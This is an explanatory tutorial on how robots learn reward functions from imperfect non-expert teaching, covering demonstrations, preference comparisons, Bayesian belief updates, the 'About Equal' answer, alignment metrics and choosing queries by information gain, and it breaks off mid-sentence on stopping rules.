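# How robots learn from people who are not experts: asking questions and coping with imperfect demonstrations

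## What people can teach a robot, and why their teaching is imperfect

In robot learning from human teaching, a person shows a robot how to do a task, or judges its attempts, instead of programming it. The teacher may guide the robot's arm by hand, choose between motions the robot proposes, or push the arm when it goes wrong. This approach suits people with no training in robotics, who usually know what they want done but cannot express it in code. But their teaching is sparse, uneven and sometimes mistaken, and much of the research is about how robots can learn from it anyway.

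One test of robot learning is to have an arm carry a full mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop and a person sitting nearby. The arm should keep the mug upright, low over the table, and away from both the laptop and the person. In versions of this task, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues asked people to correct the arm by pushing it (*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, 2017), and Merker, Walker and Bobu asked people to demonstrate the motion (*Robots That Know What to Ask*, 2026).

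### Policy, trajectory, feature and reward

The arm receives a new command many times a second. The robot's policy is the rule that picks each command from what the robot observes, such as camera images and its joint angles. Today the policy is usually a neural network. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through and actions it takes in one run of the task from start to finish. In the simulation that Merker and colleagues built, a trajectory consists of 21 snapshots, each with the arm's joint angles and the positions of the objects around it.

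A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory. Merker and colleagues use four for the mug: the gripper's horizontal distance from the laptop, its horizontal distance from the person, its height above the table, and how upright it holds the cup. The reward is a score for the whole trajectory, and most work on inferring what a teacher wants assumes that the score is a weighted sum of features:

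R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖΦₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, Φ(ξ) lists its k features, each summed over the run, and the reward weights w represent how much each feature matters to this teacher. Suppose only two features count, clearance from the laptop and from the person, and the teacher cares twice as much about the person, so w = (1, 2). A route with clearances of 6 from the laptop and 2 from the person scores 10, while a route with clearances of 3 and 5 scores 13, so the second is better. For a teacher with weights (2, 1), the scores are 14 and 11, so the first is better. Multiplying every weight by ten would not change either ranking, so Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) cap the length of w at 1 in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*.

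The list of features is a weak point. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that someone supplies it, while other researchers learn it from data or have a language model propose it. In each case, if the list has no feature for noise, a teacher who dislikes the noise of the motors cannot convey this to the robot.

### Two routes from teaching to behaviour

One way for a robot to learn from a teacher is to infer a reward, by finding feature weights that would explain what the teacher did. A planner then computes a trajectory that scores well under those weights. When the evidence consists of demonstrations, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. A major advantage is that the reward carries over to new situations. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe a person who pushes the robot's arm closer to one table. The robot then also moves closer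 to a second table, because the push changed its estimate of how much height matters. However, somebody has to provide the features and a planner that works.

Behavioral cloning doesn't use a reward. It splits each demonstration into pairs of an observation and the action the teacher took at that moment, then trains the policy by supervised learning to reproduce the action when given the observation. It needs no features or planner and works directly from camera images. But the training doesn't distinguish the actions that mattered from those that didn't. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) points out that a teacher's exploratory wobbles and useless small adjustments enter the data as positive examples. The policy also makes small errors of its own, which can compound as the arm drifts into situations the teacher never demonstrated.

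Learning from demonstration, also known as programming by demonstration, began as a way to avoid writing motion programs by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning went further by inferring what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Losey and colleagues trace it to Kalman's work on inverse optimal control in 1964 and to papers by Ng and Russell in 2000 and Abbeel and Ng in 2004. By 2008, Ziebart and colleagues had a version for demonstrations that are only roughly optimal. Research on learning rewards from comparisons grew in the 2010s. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the system compose its own questions. They preferred comparisons because, they said, people struggle to demonstrate motions on an arm with many joints and to put a number on how good a motion is.

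### What each kind of input asks of the teacher

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating every kind of teaching as a choice. The teacher picks one option from a set, and the robot infers which reward would make that option attractive. The kinds of input differ in the set of options and in the work involved in choosing from it.

| Input | What the teacher does | What the teacher is choosing from |
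|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Produces the whole motion, by moving the arm or steering it remotely | Every trajectory the arm could have followed |
| Comparison | Watches two or more motions and picks one | The motions shown |
| Correction | Notices a fault while the arm moves and pushes it | Every push the teacher could have given |
| Critique | Marks a stretch of the robot's motion as good or bad | The stretches of that same motion |

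When a person gives a demonstration or a correction, nobody lists the options they chose from, so the robot has to assume what those were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption leads to a worse estimate of the reward. For example, a teacher who cannot comfortably reach far enough to move the mug wide of the laptop will demonstrate a tighter route. If the robot assumes the wide route was available, it will conclude that the teacher preferred the tight one.

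A comparison avoids this but carries little information. The answer to a question with two options conveys at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note, whereas a single demonstration provides information about many features at once. They also caution against relying on demonstrations alone, because people do not always act as they would like a robot to act. In the driving research they cite, people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they did.

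Answering comparisons is also less physically demanding than guiding a robot by hand. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports workload ratings from 12 people who answered comparisons about the mug task and 12 others who guided a real arm through it by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the hand-guiding. Overall workload was 17.4 for the comparisons and 24.2 for the hand-guiding, but chance could explain that gap, and it almost disappeared when the physical item was left out. There is therefore no good evidence that comparisons take less mental effort.

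### Why an arm is hard to demonstrate on

Describing a mug's position and orientation takes six numbers, three for where it is and three for how it is turned. The teacher has to control all six at once while the mug moves. A typical research arm has seven joints, so the elbow can be in many different places while the mug stays in the same position and orientation. From some of those places, the arm cannot make the next movement.

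Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, measured how much the method of demonstration matters. Eight people taught a seven-jointed arm three tasks on a test board by guiding it with their hands, using a gamepad, and making tracked hand gestures. The robot then replayed each recording, usually at least three times. The gamepad worked best for picking up a peg from above, which requires little turning of the wrist, with 99.2% of replays succeeding, compared with 88.0% for hand-guiding. Hand-guiding worked best for wrapping a cable around a fixture, which requires long, continuous movement in contact with the board. It succeeded in 58.1% of replays, compared with 53.1% for the gamepad and 48.8% for gestures, and took about 24 seconds per demonstration, while the other two methods took more than a minute. Most failures were problems such as slipped grasps and misaligned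 tools, which occurred because people understood the goal but could not get the arm to carry it out cleanly. With only eight participants, the exact percentages deserve little weight, but it is plausible that the best method depends on the task.

Hand-guiding also has drawbacks. Vanc and colleagues observe that the teacher has to keep track of the whole arm, including the elbow, and can move it into a posture that works now but hinders the next movement. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) trained policies on data from one demonstrator who used three methods. Hand-guided data gave the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but fell behind on pressing the pump of a sanitizer bottle, because the recordings included where the arm went but not how hard the person pressed.

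### Who counts as a non-expert

Studies share no common threshold for who counts as a non-expert. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) set a stricter one than most in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*. Their novices had never operated a robot routinely and reported no skill at it, while their experts had research or competition experience. Even so, the novices practised for at least ten minutes and completed the task 20 times before any data counted. The 12 participants who demonstrated the mug task for Merker and colleagues rated their experience with robots at an average of 4.2 out of 7. Li and colleagues recruited university students of computer science and engineering, half of whom described themselves as experts in training robot policies. People who resemble the customers for a household robot appear less often. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement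 in Imitation Learning* (2026) is an exception. It includes a study of five older adults, and the four who gave their age were between 79 and 86.

The word "expert" is also confusing, because many papers apply it to whoever supplies the data. Li and colleagues formally define imitation learning with an "expert policy" that generates every demonstration. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that queries a "human expert", meaning an ordinary end-user. In this sense everyone is an expert on their own preferences, even someone who has never touched a robot. A method described as learning from experts may therefore learn from people with no particular skill, and readers can find out only from the description of the participants.

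### Four faults in teaching

Teaching goes wrong in at least four ways that call for different remedies: people make random slips, teach inconsistently, neglect something that matters, or cannot answer the robot's questions.

Slips are errors that the teacher did not intend. For example, a teacher may close the gripper beside the mug, or tilt the cup while trying only to push the arm down. Losey and colleagues found that people who correct an arm with many joints often fail to change only what they want to change, so a robot that learns from every aspect of the push also learns things they didn't mean to teach. Slips have no consistent direction, so they tend to cancel out with enough data. Methods that infer a reward account for slips with a choice model, which gives the assumed probability that a teacher with given reward weights picks each option.

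Demonstrations can be inconsistent even when none contains an error. One teacher may carry the mug to the left of the laptop and another to the right, and the same teacher may move briskly on one attempt and hesitate on the next. In the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, six novices succeeded in 53.3% of attempts to put a simulated mug in a box, against 90.0% for four experts who saw the same display, and the jerkiness of the novices' wrist movements varied more between successful attempts. Such differences affect the trained policy. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, trained plain behavioral cloning on 100 demonstrations at a time. On a task of fitting a square nut over a rod, the policy succeeded 58.7% of the time with data from two experienced operators and 22.0% with data from two inexperienced ones.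 That gap reflects slips and slowness as well as inconsistency, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Some inconsistency appears only in the robot's data. If a teacher watches the gripper from the side while the robot's front camera is blocked, the recorded images don't show why the gripper closes when it does.

Neglect leaves information out of the data, whereas the other faults add noise. A teacher focused on keeping the mug level might pass the laptop at 10 centimetres on one attempt and at 40 on the next. Merker and colleagues call a feature underspecified when it matters to the task but the demonstrations contain little information about it. Such features are hard to identify because a teacher who does not care about the laptop would produce the same scatter. Merker and colleagues' model gives each feature a coefficient for how much attention the teacher paid to it. When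 the laptop's coefficient is near zero, every possible weight on the laptop explains the demonstrations equally well.

The remaining fault lies in the robot's questions. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is possible. To try to narrow the range quickly, it might split it in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık and colleagues showed in 2019 that a popular rule for choosing questions can lead to questions like this. Nobody can see the difference between the two speeds, so the answer is close to a coin toss.

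Changing how the robot represents its actions can reduce the harm from inconsistency and from slips that affect only the path or timing. The usual policy outputs a command for every control step, so it copies each pause and detour. In *Keypose or Dense?*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with a policy that outputs the pose at which the current stage of the task ends and lets a controller fill in the motion. They slowed, paused and rerouted simulated demonstrations of stacking a cube. Success with step-by-step commands fell from 80.2% to 47.5%, while success with end-of-stage poses went from 83.2% to 86.2%. However, those demonstrations were scripted, and step-by-step commands did better when a real arm learned to open a drawer from human demonstrations. Using end-of-stage poses also doesn't address neglect, and may even make it worse, because a policy that keeps only the endpoints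 can lose a curve that the teacher deliberately made around the laptop.

When a teacher neglects part of a task while demonstrating it, the robot has to ask about that part. A hundred more demonstrations given with the same divided attention would leave the weight on distance from the laptop as uncertain as ten did, whereas asking the teacher to compare two routes that differ only in that distance gives direct evidence about the weight. Asking also avoids slips of the hand, since the teacher judges a motion without having to produce one, although people can still pick the wrong option. Some questions may be impossible for the teacher to answer, and the robot can reduce that risk only by considering which options a person can tell apart when it chooses what to ask.

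## How a robot turns answers into an estimate of what the teacher wants

Sadigh and colleagues set out the basic loop for learning from a teacher's answers in 2017. The robot keeps a probability distribution, called its belief, over the possible reward weights w. It uses this belief to compose a preference query, which shows the teacher two trajectories and asks which is better. The robot then updates its belief with the answer and composes the next query. In simulated driving, this system reached the desired reward faster than versions that did not choose their queries actively or did not synthesise the trajectories they showed.

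### From a choice to a probability

Suppose the teacher compares two routes for the mug, A and B, and the reward is the weighted sum w · Φ. If the teacher never made mistakes, choosing A would mean that w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) is at least zero. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) describe this geometrically in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. Each answer divides the space of possible weights in two, and the robot discards the part that contradicts the answer, leaving a shrinking region of weights consistent with every answer. Only differences between the routes count, so if both keep the mug equally upright, the answer gives no information about how much uprightness matters.

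People do make mistakes, though, and a robot that discards weights for good cannot recover from a wrong answer. Most methods therefore use a choice model that gives every option some chance:

P(teacher picks A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The odds of picking A over B are then exp(R(A) − R(B)). They are even when the rewards are equal, about 2.7 to 1 when A leads by one unit, 7.4 to 1 by two, and 20 to 1 by three. Under this model, mistakes are common between options with similar rewards and rare between options with very different ones. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues cite support for the model from psychology and neuroscience. It is also convenient because, with a linear reward, it amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences, as Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* notes. But it is an assumption, and inexperienced teachers may not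 fit it.

### Updating the belief

The robot starts with a prior, its belief before any answers. Researchers often spread the prior evenly over all weights. Demonstrations can also shape it, an option that Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, in *APReL*, built into their software library for this kind of learning. After each answer, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer | query, w) × old belief in w

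The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the robot multiplies, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

In a simple example, routes have two features, clearance from the laptop and clearance from the person. The robot considers only two pairs of weights, which it treats as equally likely. A teacher with weights (1, 0) cares only about the laptop, and a teacher with (0, 1) cares only about the person. The robot shows the teacher two routes. Route A passes two units farther from the laptop than route B and one unit closer to the person, so their features differ by (2, −1).

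For the laptop teacher, A's reward is two units higher than the other option's, so the choice model gives A a probability of 0.88. For the person teacher, A's reward is one unit lower, so its probability is 0.27. If the teacher picks A, the robot's belief in (1, 0) rises from 0.50 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77.

Suppose the teacher cares only about the laptop but picks B by mistake. Under the choice model, this happens 12% of the time. A teacher who cares about the person would pick B 73% of the time, so the belief in (1, 0) falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.73), or 0.14. If the teacher answers a later question with the same feature difference correctly, the belief rises only to 0.35. A second correct answer brings it to 0.64. One correct answer doesn't undo the mistake because B is stronger evidence than A. A teacher who cares about the laptop gives up two units of reward by picking B, while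 one who cares about the person gives up only one by picking A.

The damage from a slip also depends on how reliable the robot assumes the teacher is. Researchers can set this assumption with a number β that multiplies every reward in the choice model. With β = 3, the same slip would cut the belief in (1, 0) from 0.50 to 0.003, and one correct answer would raise it only to 0.05. With β near zero, the robot would hardly learn from any answer. Bıyık and colleagues show how to estimate such parameters along with the weights, though this takes more computation.

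Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that, given the weights, the answers are independent. If a teacher misjudges the distance to the laptop because of where they are standing, they may make the same mistake every time, and the robot will count each repetition as new evidence.

### Why the belief is a set of samples

With two candidates, the robot can store a probability for each. But real weights vary continuously, and a grid with 100 values for each of the mug task's four weights would have 100 million points. The belief also has no simple formula, because each answer multiplies it by another curve. So the robot represents the belief with a collection of sampled sets of weights, with more samples where the belief is higher.

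A common way to draw them is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which takes a random walk through the space of weights:

1. Start from any weights and propose a small random change.
2. Compute the prior times the probability of all the answers so far, for both the current and the proposed weights.
3. If the proposed weights score higher, move to them. If they score, say, 30% as high, move with a probability of 30% and otherwise stay.
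4. Record the current position and repeat.

Because the walk uses only the ratio of two scores, the robot never has to add up the belief over all possible weights. In the example, after the teacher picks A, the weights (0, 1) score 31% as high as (1, 0). A walk between the two would be at (1, 0) for 77% of its steps, the same figure Bayes' rule gave. Sadigh and colleagues used a log-concave belief, which has a single peak, so a walk cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

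The robot averages the samples to get its best estimate of the weights. To predict the answer to a new question, it averages the choice model's predictions across the samples. The spread of the samples shows which weights are still uncertain. If the weight on the laptop is similar across samples but the weight on uprightness varies widely, the robot has learned little about uprightness from the answers so far. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 samples in their 2019 simulations.

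### Letting the teacher answer "About Equal"

A forced choice between two routes that the teacher likes equally produces a coin toss, which the robot then treats as a preference. Bıyık and colleagues let the teacher answer "About Equal" instead. They add a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that the teacher can perceive, and change the probabilities to:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

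P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

When δ is zero, the third probability is zero and the model reduces to the original choice model. With δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, a teacher answers "About Equal" 46% of the time when the rewards are identical and 22% of the time when they differ by two. The table applies this to the mug example, again starting from a belief of 0.50.

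| Answer | Chance that the laptop teacher gives it, forced choice | Belief in (1, 0) afterwards | Chance with "About Equal" available | Belief in (1, 0) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 88% | 0.77 | 73% | 0.86 |
| About Equal | – | – | 22% | 0.37 |
| Route B | 12% | 0.14 | 5% | 0.09 |

The laptop teacher now picks the wrong route 5% of the time instead of 12%. Some of the earlier mistakes become "About Equal" answers, which still shift the robot's estimate in the wrong direction but do much less harm. A definite choice is also stronger evidence now, because an unsure teacher could have answered "About Equal" instead.

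The benefit is clearest when the teacher is indifferent. A third candidate, (1/3, 2/3), represents a teacher who cares twice as much about the person as about the laptop, and to whom Routes A and B are worth exactly the same. If the three candidates start out equally likely and this teacher has to pick a route at random, the robot favours one of the two wrong candidates, with a belief of 0.53 or 0.54 depending on the pick. If the teacher answers "About Equal", the correct candidate leads with 0.43. The robot can't learn from a random pick that the rewards were close.

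In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, offering "About Equal" consistently reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. To test whether the extra answers were useful, they ran a version in which the robot ignored every "About Equal". Learning got worse in three of the four tasks and hardly changed in the fourth, so the gain did not come only from avoiding mistakes. The option still worked better than forced choices when the robot did not know δ, which varied between 0 and 2 across simulated teachers. This evidence is weaker because the simulated teachers behaved as the robot's model assumed. The people in the paper's user studies answered only forced choices.

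### Measuring how close the estimate is

To track learning, researchers often report alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and the estimated weights. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Bıyık and colleagues average it over the M samples of the belief:

alignment = (1/M) × Σ (w_true · w_sample) / (‖w_true‖ ‖w_sample‖)

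The cosine ignores the length of the weights, which has no effect on how trajectories rank.

Researchers compute alignment in different ways. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), Bıyık and Sadigh average the samples and then take the cosine of the average. In the mug example, after a laptop teacher picks route A, this method gives 0.96, while taking the cosine of each sample and averaging the results gives 0.77 for the same belief. Alignment figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

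A bigger problem is that alignment does not measure behaviour. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that must drive a smooth curve to a goal, where a user cares equally about a short path and a gentle ride. Two estimates that split the weight between these features 40–60 and 60–40 both have an alignment of 0.98. The 40–60 estimate gives the better path for one goal, but for another it does worse than the 60–40 estimate, whose path is as good as the user's ideal. A planner can switch abruptly from one route to another when the weights change slightly, and alignment does not measure where those switches occur.

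Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that an alignment below a perfect 1 does not limit how much reward the robot can lose. This is a worst-case result, but their simulations suggest that the problem is common. Across three planning tasks, the correlation between alignment and the reward the robot collected averaged between 0.41 and 0.45. For individual combinations of user and situation, it ranged from −0.39 to 0.96.

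A robot can also behave well when its estimate of the weights is inaccurate. In a driving simulation with ten features, Wilde and colleagues gave the robot 20 answers from simulated teachers who could choose "About Equal". Alignment reached only 0.77, yet the robot's best trajectory earned 97% of the reward of the teacher's ideal trajectory. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, explain that this happens because many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so a robot can waste questions on finding the exact weights.

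Measuring the collected reward is more direct, but the result holds only for the situations tested. When Wilde and Alonso-Mora compared training with test situations, the correlation in collected reward averaged 0.80 for a drink-serving robot but less than 0.5 for two driving tasks. Both measures also require the true weights, which nobody knows for a real person. Studies with people therefore tend to check how well the learned reward predicts answers the robot has not seen. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses this check alongside alignment even in simulation. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a related score, from −1 to 1, for how closely the reward's ranking of behaviours matches the person's. For a household robot, these checks are more useful than a high alignment with a simulated teacher, although prediction scores can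 make a poor estimate look good when the person's answers are very noisy.

### Preferences that a weighted sum cannot express

Under a weighted sum, more of a feature is always better or always worse. Suppose a teacher wants the mug about 15 centimetres above the table. A positive weight on height favours lifting it as high as possible and a negative weight favours keeping it as low as possible, so no weight expresses the preference. A designer could replace height with distance from 15 centimetres, but would need to know the preferred height in advance. The driving simulation in *Asking Easy Questions* treats speed this way, using the squared difference from a fixed target as the feature. The robot can therefore learn how much a teacher cares about the target speed, but not that they would prefer a different one. Researchers accept the restriction largely because it keeps the Bayesian calculation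 manageable.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. It still takes a list of features as input, but the reward can rise or fall at any point in a feature's range. The model assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. The strength of this link is roughly exp(−θd²), where d is the distance between the two trajectories' features and θ sets how quickly the link weakens with distance. When a teacher prefers one golf shot to another, the robot raises its reward estimate for the preferred shot and shots like it, and lowers its estimate for the rejected shot and shots like that one.

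The choice model also differs slightly, using the cumulative normal curve of the reward difference as the probability of picking A. This curve has nearly the same S-shape as the exponential model's. After an answer, the exact belief is no longer a Gaussian process, so the robot approximates it with one. It finds the most probable reward values and fits a bell-shaped distribution around them, a technique called the Laplace approximation. This gives every trajectory an estimated reward and an uncertainty, without a random walk.

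Bıyık and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in simulations of driving and of a robot tossing an object into baskets. When the simulated teacher's true reward was a curved function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted choices better, and the linear model's results varied widely between teachers. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it. Each comparison covered only five simulated teachers.

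They then had ten people teach a real robot arm a form of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or the targets' locations, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 15 comparisons for each of three methods, plus five randomly chosen comparisons as a test. They then rated the best shot each method learned.

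| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions beat each of the other methods on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant. But a linear reward was bound to struggle on this task. With only speed and angle as features, its best shot always lies near a corner of the range, so it can never favour a target in the middle. Adding features for the distance to each target would have solved this problem, but someone would have had to tell the robot where the targets were. The study shows that a flexible reward helps when a preference peaks somewhere the designer did not anticipate, and that 15 answers can be enough to find the peak when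 there are two features.

It is less clear how well this extends to tasks with many features, because more features require much more computation. Someone also still has to choose the features. Neural networks can represent even more complicated rewards, but Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues note in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (2023) that these networks typically need tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than one person could reasonably answer for a household robot.

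## How the robot chooses its next question

In published studies, one person typically answers 15 to 150 comparisons per task, and a household user would probably put up with fewer. Yet a robot arm could generate millions of pairs of routes to ask about. Most of these pairs would teach it little, because the two routes have nearly the same features or because earlier answers already make the reply predictable. The robot therefore uses its current belief to score candidate pairs by how useful the teacher's answer is likely to be, and shows the teacher the pair with the best score. Researchers first used a score called volume removal, but many later studies use information gain instead.

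### Volume removal

After each answer, the robot multiplies its belief in each set of weights by the probability of that answer under those weights. Before the robot rescales them, the results add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removed. Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 system chose the question that would remove the most volume on average.

To calculate this, the robot first forecasts the answer by averaging the choice model over its belief. If its forecast probability for answer A is p(A), that answer leaves a total of p(A) and removes 1 − p(A). Weighting each possible answer q by its forecast probability gives:

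expected volume removed = Σ p(q) × (1 − p(q)) = 1 − Σ p(q)²

If the robot is 90% sure that the teacher will pick A over B, the query scores 0.18. If it considers both choices equally likely, the query scores 0.5, the maximum for a query with two options. So the rule picks questions whose answers the robot cannot predict, much as a good player of twenty questions tries to halve the remaining possibilities.

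However, an answer can also be unpredictable because the teacher has no basis for choosing. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that a query showing the same trajectory several times gets the highest possible score. The proof takes three steps:

1. With K options, the forecast probabilities add up to one, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K. No query can score more than 1 − 1/K.
2. If all K options are the same trajectory, they have the same reward under any weights, so the choice model gives each a probability of 1/K.
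3. The robot's forecast for each option is then also 1/K, and the query scores exactly 1 − 1/K.

But the robot learns nothing from the teacher's answer to this query, because the answer multiplies the robot's belief in every set of weights by the same number, and rescaling then undoes the change.

In the mug example, a robot that followed this rule exactly would ask a useless question. It would show route A twice, which scores 0.5, instead of asking for the earlier comparison of routes A and B, which scores 0.489. In that comparison, a laptop teacher would pick A 88% of the time and a person teacher 27%, so the forecast for A is 57% if both teachers are equally likely.

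Robots that used volume removal still learned. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search. The score has many local peaks, so the search often stops at a query that scores lower but is more informative. Letting the teacher answer "About Equal" also helps, because identical routes no longer reach the maximum score. They still come close, scoring 0.64 when the perception threshold δ is 1, compared with a maximum of 0.67 for three possible answers.

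### Information gain

Information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has 0.29 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The information gain of a query is the entropy of the belief now, minus the entropy the robot expects after the answer:

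information gain = H(w) − average of H(w | answer)

Calculating it in this form is slow, because the robot would need a new belief for every possible answer to every candidate query. Bayes' rule provides a shortcut. It implies that P(w | answer) / P(w) equals P(answer | w) / P(answer), so the answer carries exactly as much information about the weights as the weights carry about the answer. The same quantity can therefore be written as:

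information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

Here H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the teacher will say. The subtracted term is the teacher's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weights the robot considers possible. A query scores well if the robot cannot predict the answer but the teacher would give it confidently.

With M samples of the weights, the calculation becomes:

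information gain ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | w) log₂ [P(q | w) / p(q)]

This uses only the samples the robot already has, so it takes about as much computation as volume removal. Drawing the samples is harder when the reward is a neural network with many parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) proposes a method for that case.

The table compares two queries when the robot considers two teachers equally likely. In the mug task, the coin-flip query could show the same route twice. The reliable query could show two routes, one of which passes about three units farther from the laptop and three units closer to the person than the other.

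| | Coin-flip query | Reliable query |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the laptop teacher picks A | 50% | 95% |
| Chance that the person teacher picks A | 50% | 5% |
| Robot's forecast for A | 50% | 50% |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Teacher's own uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal gives the two queries the same score because it depends only on the robot's forecast of the person's answer. Information gain scores the earlier comparison of routes A and B at 0.30 bits and gives the lowest possible score, zero, to showing A twice, where the answer is a coin flip.

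This result requires no added bonus for easy questions, but it does depend on the choice model. If the robot assumes a more reliable teacher, by raising the multiplier β on every reward from 1 to 3, the comparison of A and B scores 0.85 bits instead of 0.30. As β grows further, the teacher's modelled uncertainty disappears for every pair that isn't an exact tie, and information gain ranks two-option queries in the same order as volume removal. A robot that overestimates its teacher's reliability will therefore go back to asking whether the teacher prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Merker and colleagues use the choice model to steer the robot's questions, adjusting it so that information gain favours queries about features the teacher neglected while demonstrating.

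### Do people find these questions easier?

The 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues also contains the experiments that established information gain in this field. They began with four simulated tasks:

- controlling an abstract system with six state variables,
- driving a car near another vehicle,
- tossing an object into baskets, and
- reaching past obstacles with a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base.

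In each task, 100 randomly drawn sets of weights served as simulated users, and the robot chose its queries from a fixed pool of 500,000 randomly generated ones. The robot learned the weights faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks, both with and without the "About Equal" option. Information gain also outperformed volume removal in a repeat of three of the tasks without the fixed pool.

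The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to information-gain queries than to volume-removal queries, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than to randomly chosen ones. Much of the advantage in ease therefore comes from a defect of volume removal, which preferentially selects questions whose options the user values almost equally. It isn't good evidence that information gain finds unusually easy questions.

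The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features, described in plain language, to help them answer consistently. Each then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. After every question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

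People rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, while information gain avoided them. That difference was significant for driving and tossing but not for the Fetch robot. At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants watched the best trajectory under each method's learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain. The researchers skipped this test for the Fetch robot because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long.

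This is good evidence that information gain works better than volume removal for real people, but weaker evidence of how well the method would serve a household user. The paper doesn't report the participants' experience with robots, and ranking the features beforehand probably made their answers more consistent than a typical user's. The participants also didn't answer any random questions. The small mini-golf study described earlier did include them, and the questions the robot chose led to better predictions.

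### Looking one question ahead

Ideally, the robot would plan a whole series of questions, including what to ask after each possible answer. But finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in general. So the robot uses a greedy method. It asks the question with the highest current score, updates its belief based on the answer, and repeats.

Greedy choices have a performance guarantee when the score is submodular, meaning that adding a question to a list never raises the score more than adding it to a shorter part of the same list. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues argued that information gain is submodular, so a greedy robot could collect a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best possible series by asking log(1/ε) times as many questions. Collecting 95% of the information would take about three times as many. The argument assumed a finite pool of queries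 and ignored sampling errors.

Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the guarantee in their 2020 paper. When each question depends on earlier answers, the guarantee requires returns to diminish after every possible set of answers, a stronger condition called adaptive submodularity. Information gain doesn't meet it. For example, if the robot is 95% sure that its teacher cares about the laptop, another reliable query of the kind in the table is worth only 0.17 bits. If the teacher gives the unexpected answer, the robot's belief falls to 50–50, and the next such query is worth more, at 0.71 bits.

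The guarantee for volume removal covers only the volume removed. Showing the same route twice removes as much volume as any query can, so coming close to the maximum is a poor measure of how much the robot learns. Ellis and colleagues note that commonly used scores generally lack adaptive submodularity. The case for greedy selection therefore rests on experiments.

### When to stop asking

Each answer takes the teacher's time, and later answers usually add less. Bıyık and colleagues handle this by giving every query a cost and subtracting it from the information gain. The robot stops when even the best remaining query costs more than it is worth:

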